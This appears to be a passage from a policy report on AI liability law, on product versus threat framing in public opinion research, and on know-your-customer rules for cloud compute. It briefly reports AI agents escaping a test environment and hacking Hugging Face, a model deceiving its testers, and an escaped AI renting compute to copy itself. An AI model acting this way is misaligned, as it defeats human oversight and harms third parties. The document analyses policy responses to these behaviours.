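Legislators can settle the product question by defining AI as a product, and the AI LEAD Act would do so nationally. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could not escape liability by saying that nobody planned them. The bill also declares that it does not implicate expressive speech, but the courts would decide that. It would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this may be unfair to defendants. The bill went to the Senate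 Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Members of Congress have proposed wider and narrower versions. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 includes similar liability rules in a package of nearly 300 pages, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

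Hawley has explicitly argued for treating AI as a product rather than a threat. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would not say whether AI could destroy humanity, and he objected to executives who warn of the end of the world but don't accept blame. Yet the bill he announced with Senator Chris Murphy the following week addresses a danger those executives describe. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that their AI agents could hack computers and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

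The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislators to copy. Neither has legal force on its own. The first, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether people could control it, how well the developer protected it from misuse, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. The act would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability onto smaller firms.

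The bill covers more than its sponsor's summary suggests, so a legislator who relied on the summary would be voting for a broader law than they expected. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says the bill applies only to general-purpose models trained with 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) and makes only their developers liable. But the bill defines a frontier model by what it could do without human control, such as cause death or serious injury. The compute figure is one of two ways to qualify as a developer, and it appears in brackets, so each state could change it. Distributors and deployers can also be liable, and "deployer" includes a person who uses the model only for themselves.

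*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) goes further for disasters by treating the development and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would have to pay for a catastrophe without any proof of carelessness or defect, though victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove a flaw in decisions made inside a few laboratories.

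The European Union already has laws of both kinds. Its AI Act of 2024 follows the pattern of EU rules for machinery and medical devices. The maker of a high-risk system must check it against set requirements, declare that it complies and attach the CE mark before selling it. In most cases the maker does the checking itself, so the process is much less demanding than drug approval. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems are among the last. Separate rules require developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

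The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm that defects cause after sale, without proof of carelessness. When technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one if the claimant shows it is likely. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

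### Does human-like language let companies off?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, wants people to stop talking about chatbots as if they think and decide. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, argue that such language makes the software seem responsible and draws attention away from the company. They object to headlines saying ChatGPT "encouraged" a man to isolate himself, and would say that a chatbot produced inconsistent outputs, not that it changed its mind.

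Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the argument to legislation. A law that describes an AI system as deciding who gets a loan, for example, obscures the fact that people chose the training data and set the minimum score for approval, and that the bank decided to rely on that score. Brookings would reserve "decide" for people and institutions and have statutes name the company responsible for each step.

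Naming the responsible company is good drafting even if describing AI in human terms doesn't shift blame away from that company. The evidence that it does is limited. Brookings cites research showing that people attribute human traits to machines and trust human-like ones more, but not research showing that juries or legislators then excuse the maker. In *Garcia*, the companies raised a First Amendment defense and did not blame the chatbot. Human-like language can even help a plaintiff. If a developer's staff wrote in a report that a model had deceived its testers, the victim's lawyer could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger.

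*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* discusses state bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood, partly to keep companies from using their AI tools as scapegoats. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would also rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji regard talk of extremely capable AI as a distraction from present harms, while the institute considers such systems a grave danger. They still agree that the maker should be responsible for the product, so that principle does not depend on who is right about the technology.

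### Where liability runs out

A lawsuit can recover damages only if someone is alive to bring it, the defendant has money, and there is proof of what caused the harm. An ordinary chatbot injury can meet all of these conditions, but the worst outcomes may meet none. Heirs could still go to court after a disaster that killed 100,000 people, but nobody could sue after human extinction, so no company will take more care to prevent extinction for fear of a judgment.

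The limit on what a company can pay matters even for disasters far smaller than extinction. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would prevent far more expected damage than it cost, but the company would save money by leaving it out. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap up to the limit of the policy, but neither of the institute's bills requires it. The AI LEAD Act would let a victim sue the deployer if the developer is insolvent. That could help the man with the mushroom, but a hospital that licensed the model could not pay for a national disaster.

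Product liability is even harder to apply to openly released models. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can then run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a major change that it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Under the institute's stricter bills, a developer could not blame a change that it should have known the release would make possible, and it would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. But the catastrophe bill exempts universities, and a foreign developer with no American assets might ignore a judgment. The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from the American market until they appointed an agent to receive lawsuits, but this would not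 remove copies that people had already downloaded.

When someone deliberately misuses an AI model, it can be hard to prove that the model contributed to the harm. Suppose a group releases a pathogen after consulting two chatbots, a shelf of journals and a trained biologist. A court would have to decide whether the attack would have happened without one particular developer's model. If the group ran the model on its own computers, there may be no record that it used the model.

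The law does not automatically excuse a maker when someone else misuses a product. The AI LEAD Act covers foreseeable misuse, and the institute's product bill takes into account how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Sharkey cites a Supreme Court case in which the maker of a turbine could be liable for asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to act if it learned that people were retraining the generator to produce sexual images of children. But the Court's rule covered parts that the turbine needed to work, whereas a chatbot works without a terrorist's modifications.

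Lawsuits over small accidents can help prevent large ones. If an AI agent breaks into a clinic's network and deletes its records, the clinic can sue the developer, which can afford to pay. The safeguard that the developer then adds may also prevent an attack on a power grid. Courts could strengthen this incentive by awarding punitive damages that reflect the larger disaster the same fault might have caused. But this works only if the small accidents come first and have the same cause as the large one. A near miss, in which nobody is harmed, produces no lawsuit, so regulators would learn of it only if companies had to report such incidents.

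Testing before release also covers some of what liability misses, because it doesn't require a victim or a company rich enough to pay for the damage. The institute's product bill encourages testing indirectly, by having courts examine a company's testing after something has gone wrong. This gives a company reason to test for harms it expects to face in court, but much less reason to test for harms that would bankrupt it anyway. A legal duty to test, with a regulator able to block the release, would apply to both kinds of harm. It would still do little about a model that someone alters after downloading it.

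### Product rules can increase monitoring too

Under product law, makers are also expected to keep watching for danger after a sale, which for a chatbot can mean watching the customers. Under the institute's product bill, a court would consider whether a developer had suitable "usage-monitoring measures" and monitored the model's behaviour after release. The developer would have to keep logs of that behaviour for at least six years. If the developer could not produce the logs, the court could assume they would have counted against it.

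The bill does not require these logs to include conversations, but it sets no privacy limits on them either. A chatbot's behaviour consists largely of its replies, and its logs are hard to interpret without the messages it was answering, so a cautious company would probably keep everything. A product law can also restrict how long companies keep such records, as New Jersey's A5607 does with its two-year limit on keeping chat logs.

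Victims also benefit from these records. Garcia's complaint, for example, quoted her son's conversations at length. Legislators could require developers to keep all test results, but to keep conversations only when someone reports an injury or the user asks. A family could then still prove its case, and the company would not have to store everyone else's conversations for six years.

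## Does calling AI a product win more support than calling it a threat?

No experiment appears to have compared the two frames directly. Such an experiment would tell a random half of respondents that AI companies should have to show their product is safe, and the other half that AI could help terrorists or escape human control. It would then ask everyone about the same rule, such as mandatory testing before release.

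Indirect evidence suggests that calling AI a product rather than a threat makes only a small difference to support for regulation. Messages critical of AI raise that support slightly. When people have to pick the most compelling message, they choose ones about jobs and children over ones about extinction, but this doesn't measure whether those messages increase support for a rule.

The design closest to a direct test is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compare two hypothetical AI regulations. The regulations differ in whether government authorities or technology firms write them, whether they apply nationally or internationally, and whether their purpose is people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Varying these features at random lets researchers isolate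 the effect of the stated purpose. But "safety against AI harms" describes both a rule against faulty chatbots and a rule against engineered plagues, so even a large effect would not show whether calling AI a product or a threat wins more support.

### Critical messages move opinion a little

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment in a nationally representative online survey, used the shortest messages. Some people read a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (which the researchers called "social progress"). Others read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity ("Pandora's box"). Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves but changed how people responded to the sentences.

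In May 2024 another team surveyed 3,165 Americans using material closer to real news. One group read a mock article about what AI could do for jobs, health care, public safety and education. A second group read an article of about the same length on how AI could go wrong in those areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text about either the energy AI could save or the energy it consumes, or no text. Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

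| What people read | What the question measured | Result, compared with people who read no message |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence on AI's dangers, including the end of humanity | Share who support developing AI | 55%, against 58% |
| A sentence on social progress through AI | The same | 59%, against 58% |
| A 405-word article on AI's risks | Importance of federal regulation, from 1 to 7 | Up 0.21 |
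| A 426-word article on AI's benefits | The same | No significant change |
| A text on the energy AI consumes | Support for environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 to 100 | Up 5.4 |
| A text on the energy AI could save | The same | Down 4.2, not significant |

These effects are small. A rise of 0.21 is 3.5% of the range of a seven-point scale, and a rise of 5.4 is 2.7% of the range of the energy experiment's scale. The energy result's statistical significance also depends on the choice of test. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect change only in the direction they had predicted. With a two-sided test, the effect would fall just short of the usual cut-off for significance.

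The critical messages changed people's opinions of AI much more than their support for regulating it. The text on energy use lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for regulation by only 5, both on 200-point scales. The article on risks cut support for developing AI by 0.67 points, about three times its effect on support for regulation. One likely reason is that many people already wanted regulation before they read anything. In the energy experiment, the control group's support for regulation averaged 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

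Another weakness of the articles experiment is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a check that did not apply to the control group. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, as well as better informed.

None of these messages presents AI only as a product. The article on risks covered unreliable systems, lost jobs, unfeeling robots and more surveillance, so it partly criticized bad products and partly warned of danger. The "Pandora's box" sentence is closer to a pure threat frame, but the researchers asked about developing, funding and banning AI, not about testing it or suing its makers.

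Job losses can also raise support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about automation replacing workers raised support among people who knew more about technology. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) adds evidence from outside the United States, from a survey in 11 countries in spring 2024. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest in scenarios where job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the scenarios differed in their facts and not just in emphasis. But they shifted opinion across the political spectrum, including among voters on the radical right.

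The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to talk about social issues, gives the plainest advice to call AI a product. "AI is not good or evil. It's a product," a member of its staff writes in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, published in The Contrarian. The article argues that people who hear that AI is unstoppable, whether it leads to paradise or apocalypse, conclude that no law could restrain it. It also argues that talk of "rogue" agents makes people think about punishing the software when they should be examining the company that built it.

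That argument is sensible, but the institute's published experiments do not test it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. People read a short message or none, then rated policies such as allowing citizens to sue companies whose AI products cause harm. All the messages were about how AI works and the bias in it. They differed in, for example, whether they stressed the government's responsibility or society's, and whether they appealed to fairness or rights. No group read about catastrophe. Several policy questions used the word "product" for AI in every group, so the answers can't show how the word affects support. ChatGPT came out partway through the surveys, when few people had used a chatbot like it.

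### Most voters already want AI companies to pay for harm

Calling AI a product may add little support for liability, because most voters already favor it. In a poll for The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% of American voters said that companies definitely or probably should be legally liable if following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. The poll also found that 75% would hold chatbots to the same legal standards as licensed professionals when they give medical advice, and 73% when they give financial advice. Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers.

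The Argument doesn't give the poll's sample size. Liability was popular when the question described a product that hurt someone, but the poll used only one wording, so it can't show whether that description increased support. The question also didn't cover whether a company should pay even if it had been careful, as strict liability would require. It brings to mind a user hurt by bad advice, and people might answer differently about a stranger attacked by a user.

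Many people seem to place AI among dangerous products without prompting from advocates. In a survey of 2,840 voters, Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) found that 57% supported significant regulation of AI, compared with 61% for pharmaceuticals and 47% for airlines. Some voters may have thought airlines already have enough rules, so the results don't show that voters want stricter rules for chatbots than for aircraft. Asked who should be responsible for AI safety, 43% chose the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. Advocates of the product frame could read the 43% as a demand that companies answer for what they sell, but lobbyists could read it as support for self-regulation.

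Opponents of regulation can also use the product frame. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the most advanced models for failing to take reasonable care. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in The Argument, compared AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody can build one that works only in blenders, so he would regulate the blender. The Argument replies that a consumer chatbot results from thousands of design decisions, and that nearly everyone uses it in an app its maker controls. This is a good answer for a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, but a weaker one for a model that someone downloads and retrains to help make a weapon, because Ng's comparison fits that case fairly well.

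### Jobs and children against extinction

Some advocates of AI safety now ask which message would make people act, rather than which frame wins support for a rule. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

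The researchers used a best-worst choice method, which market researchers call MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw a random four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. A message scores high if people often pick it as best and seldom as worst, and about zero if they pick it equally often as either. The method prevents respondents from rating everything as important, a common problem when people score messages one at a time.

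The message about jobs came first and the one about children second. The message about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

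This is good evidence that extinction is a poor message to open with. It is weaker evidence about policy, because the respondents chose between messages and did not say whether they supported any rule. The test was meant to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody had to do either. The scores also only compare the six themes with each other, so they don't measure how many people each theme would persuade on its own.

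Three messages is a small sample for a whole theme. One mental health message, a story about an AI therapist, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Unlucky wording might also have lowered the score for existential risk. The researchers also have a stake in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public.

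The ranking doesn't follow the split between product and threat either. Messages about children are close to the product frame, since the best-known cases are lawsuits over a company's chatbot, but messages about jobs are not, because an AI system that replaces a clerk is doing what its maker sold it to do. Messages about weapons of mass destruction clearly belong to the threat frame, yet they did better than messages about mental health, a typical complaint about a product. The results fit the simpler explanation that people respond to harms they can picture happening to someone they know.

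Even a compelling message may not move people to political action. In the same project's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw job loss as a problem for the government to fix. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

A British trial ranked job losses lower than the slogan ranking did, but put extinction in the same place. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* sets out a plan by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, to test how different AI harms affect people's intentions and behaviour. Campaigners report that the trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index seems to set the strongest harm at 100, so the scores are not percentages of people.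 More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Random assignment and a real petition make this trial a better test of mobilisation than a ranking of slogans.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction did poorly in the message test. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with events unconnected to their own lives. These are established findings about people in general, but the test can't show that any of them explains this result.

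The authors also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which got the public to think about mass death in a nuclear war. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that people can face the idea of mass death when they know what it would look like.

### Have extinction warnings failed?

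Campaigners who want to stop warning about extinction often say that the warnings have backfired. They cite a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries as showing that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But in November 2025, two of Seismic's own staff and their co-authors from other organisations wrote that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. They were apparently citing the same survey, along with a 2023 British government study.

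Seismic carried out its fieldwork in June 2025. One month of interviews can't show a change over two years, so the 67% must come from an earlier poll, which may well have asked a different question or sampled different countries. The 36% might also count only people who gave a stronger answer than the 60% does, though that is a guess. Without two matching questions, the reported fall should not count as evidence. The claim that concern held steady is only slightly more reliable, because it also compares different polls.

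Critics also point to small crowds. The largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI drew around 300 people in London in early 2026, fewer than some local campaigns against data centres attract. But according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, half of the marchers came with PauseAI, which warns of extinction, and half with Pull the Plug, which is concerned with the harms AI already does, so the two messages drew equally small crowds that day.

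Politicians have responded better than the public to warnings about extinction. ControlAI, a campaign group with about three full-time policy advisers in Britain, had no contacts in the British parliament in December 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that sixteen months later, 125 parliamentarians from several parties had signed the group's statement recognising extinction risk and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Politicians risk little by signing a statement, and the evaluation is sympathetic to ControlAI, recommending that it receive more money. Still, a message that fails to move the public can persuade a legislator who has half an hour to hear the argument and ask questions.

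In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems. These results contradict some critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

How worried people seem about AI depends heavily on whether the pollster suggests that it could cause extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. By contrast, 63% of Americans in a September 2026 Politico poll said AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The surveys took place in different countries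 and about two years apart, so not all of the gap is due to wording. But it is much easier to agree that AI might be dangerous than to think of it unprompted.

In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. At least 15% of Americans must therefore see some risk of extinction but not favour a pause.

People sometimes put catastrophe first when they are asked what the government should do and don't have to rank slogans. Australians who could choose three AI priorities for their government most often chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, according to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*. At least a quarter chose each of several other priorities, including safety audits before release, liability for AI companies and preventing human extinction. Many respondents evidently didn't feel they had to choose between treating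 AI as a product and treating it as a threat.

Opinion may also have changed since the message tests. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a New Republic article by an American congressional candidate, reports that voters mostly raised children, scams and work, but also talked increasingly about existential risk. A 73-year-old watermelon grower complained about fuel and fertiliser costs, then asked about "these rogue bots". One candidate's anecdotes are not a representative sample, and this candidate had long been looking for excuses to talk about AI. But the message test dates from October 2025, and events the following summer gave people something new to picture.

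### A real incident persuaded where warnings did not

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, covers focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Participants used a dial to record their reactions as they listened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident happened, or at least became widely known, between two rounds of the focus groups, so Engagious was able to change its script.

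The scripts began with current problems, such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then moved to future catastrophes and ended with six measures. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

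That is the best sign so far that advocates can win support for testing without calling AI a threat. But the participants had just heard a list of other complaints about AI, so the groups show only that some reason was enough, not that advocates have to call AI a product.

The first script also asked people to worry about catastrophe because three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future risks as fearmongering.

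Focus groups can help explain why people react as they do, but they are a poor way to measure how many would react that way. Engagious does not state how many people took part or who paid for the research. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, admitting in the second version that AI risk sounds like science fiction and calling AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. The result still fits the example of *The Day After*, since in both cases people took a disaster seriously once they could picture it.

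National polls don't show a similar jump. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of 1,277 adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. A change that small could be due to chance. By September, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. Most people will only see a headline, which probably changes opinions less than a careful explanation in a moderated session.

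Conservatives in the groups were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrust bureaucracy. This complicates any future test of the product frame, which tends to come with specific duties such as a safety check or a recall. If the product frame won more support than a vague warning about superintelligence, the reason might be that it was more specific, and a threat message that proposed the same safety check might do just as well.

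### Fear and support go together, but which comes first?

One finding seems to favour calling AI a threat. Bullock and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 and found that perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. They measured perceived risk as average agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.

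The link is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. Among people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher, support for slowing AI development was 0.49 standard deviations higher (about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale), and support for banning certain advanced AI was 0.59 higher (about one point). The figures account for differences in demographics and in trust in government, AI companies and AI itself.

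The survey can't show that frightening people would increase their support by similar amounts, because it recorded fear and support at the same time and didn't try to change either. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may both want to restrain them and readily believe that their products are dangerous. Bullock and colleagues accounted for trust in those companies, but no survey measures everything that might make a person both fear AI and support regulating it.

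The format of the questions may have inflated the link, though it is unlikely to explain a relationship this strong. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements or the three statements about bans raised a respondent's score, so a general tendency to agree with statements could have pushed up both scores. One of the three statements about slowing AI was worded the other way, which would weaken this effect, and the link with slowing was indeed weaker.

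The scale also measures much more than fear of extinction. Respondents agreed least with the extinction statement, which averaged 3.9 (4 is neutral), and most with the statement about future generations, which averaged 5.1. A parent worried about chatbots could score high on perceived risk without thinking that AI will kill everyone, so the finding is also compatible with the product frame.

Even if fear does cause support, a warning has no effect unless it makes people more afraid. Conservatives in the first round of Engagious groups did not believe the warnings they heard. The experiment with mock articles gives a better idea of what a message can do, because it changed what people read and then measured the result, which was a gain of a fifth of a point.

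### Consent to testing is not consent to tracking

Even if calling AI a product wins more support, it would help some measures more than others. The idea that a maker should show its product is safe supports testing, audits and liability, all of which bind the developer. It gives no obvious reason to record where a chip is, because a chip works as well in a smuggler's data centre as in a hospital. A government tracks the chip because of what its owner might do.

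Some product rules require sellers to identify buyers. American pharmacies check the identity of people who buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine and record the sale, because some buyers use the drug to make methamphetamine. Although the medicine isn't faulty, the law treats every customer as a possible drug maker, and its supporters have to persuade people that the threat is serious enough to justify that. Advocates of know-your-customer rules for cloud computing would face the same task, whatever they called the product.

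The difficulty is greater with monitoring how people use AI. In the product frame, the law protects the user from the company. When a company scans conversations for signs of a bioweapon, it treats the user as a suspect. A voter who supports chatbot regulation because of a teenager's suicide might accept a system that detects a child in distress, but has been given no reason to let a company read an adult's questions about chemistry.

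The message tests can't show how far support would carry over to measures that monitor buyers and users, because they barely cover such measures. Of the six policies in the Engagious groups, only export controls concern who gets the chips, and the script summary includes no means of tracking them. Conservatives, who worried more than liberals about China using the chips against the United States, had a security reason to want those controls. Advocates may need to present AI as a threat to win support for monitoring measures in particular, even though people find the most extreme version of that message the least compelling.

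Messages that win support for AI regulation can also make monitoring harder to defend later. Engagious's script opened with current problems, including privacy, and the mock article on AI's risks warned of more surveillance. A campaign that used either message would tell people to support regulation partly because AI companies know too much about them. If the campaign then asked those companies to scan every conversation, opponents could use its earlier message against it.

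## How would rules against catastrophic AI risk be enforced, and what would enforcers see?

To stop someone from building a dangerous AI system, or from using one to plan an attack, an enforcer first has to find them. Companies already hold much of the information that would help. A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips and how long they run, and a chip maker can find out roughly where a chip is. A chatbot company can read everything its customers type. Only the chatbot company would see people's private thoughts, and its searches would probably produce by far the most false alarms.

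### Who is renting the chips?

Few developers own enough chips to train a leading model, so most rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2023 American providers had no general duty to verify who their customers were. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a duty, modelled on the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity.

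Their scheme would apply only to customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model (one of the most capable and potentially dangerous models). They suggested an initial threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4, then a leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time.

A customer above that threshold would give the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a general description of what it wanted the compute for. Its owners and key staff would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would keep these records itself and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on an American export blacklist or its funding was unclear.

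Other parts of the suggested profile would flag more innocent people. The profile could include a director's affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern", or a login from such a country. A start-up whose chief scientist holds a visiting post in Shanghai might end up in a government file even though nobody at the company had done anything wrong.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The requirement had no compute threshold and covered even free trials.

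Suppose a student in Nairobi rents a small server for her website. She would have to give her name, address, email, phone number and payment details. Each time she logged in to manage the server, the provider would record the time and her IP address, which identifies her internet connection. The provider would keep her file for at least two years after she closed the account or last used it. The proposal left out national identity numbers, which the bureau thought unnecessary and too burdensome to check.

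Her file would normally stay with the provider unless investigators asked for it. Each year, the provider would give the government a description of its identity checks, the number of its customers, and details of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. American customers would be exempt, but the provider would have to confirm that they were American, and it could hardly do so without asking them for information too. Age checks on chatbots similarly require information from adults to establish that they are not minors.

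Under the proposal, a provider would also have to tell the Commerce Department within 15 days once it knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer's order could train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated compute, the dates of the training run and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. The department could then ask for more information. The proposal didn't require a judge's approval for the report or the follow-up requests.

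i2Coalition (2024), an internet industry group, told the department that the rule had "fatal flaws" and would harm internet users around the world who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. That objection is stronger against the identity check than against the training report. The student's file has nothing to do with AI, while the report would concern a few very large customers.

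Under the proposal, a provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran a programme to detect abuse, which would mean looking for suspicious activity in customers' accounts. Voluntary help to investigators would count in its favour. Customers might then reveal less when they signed up, but the provider would watch them more closely afterwards, and some might have disliked that more than the identity checks.

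*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The legal basis for the training reports was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Since then, the US government has focused on keeping Chinese companies away from American chips. Export controls covered selling the chips to China but not renting them out. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had understood that providing computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the government control remote use too. The Senate had not passed it more than ten months later, according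 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

The Commerce Department acted without the bill on 16 November, announcing a rule against remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Providers need to know who their customers are to turn away Chinese companies, so such a rule encourages identity checks even where there is no general duty to verify customers. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that the House bill could lead American authorities to make Asian cloud providers verify their customers.

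A rule aimed at China would miss a dangerous project in Texas. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud providers also keep records on domestic customers who use enough compute for a frontier model. It would include companies' use of their own data centres, because the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or with their close partners. Providers would then be keeping records on themselves or their business partners, so a regulator would need some way to check those records.

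Egan and Heim also say that identity checks could hinder an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. Such a system might try to rent compute to run more copies of itself, which would be harder if providers dealt only with real legal entities.

A know-your-customer rule works only if providers expect a penalty for breaking it. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

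### What can a provider infer from the bill?

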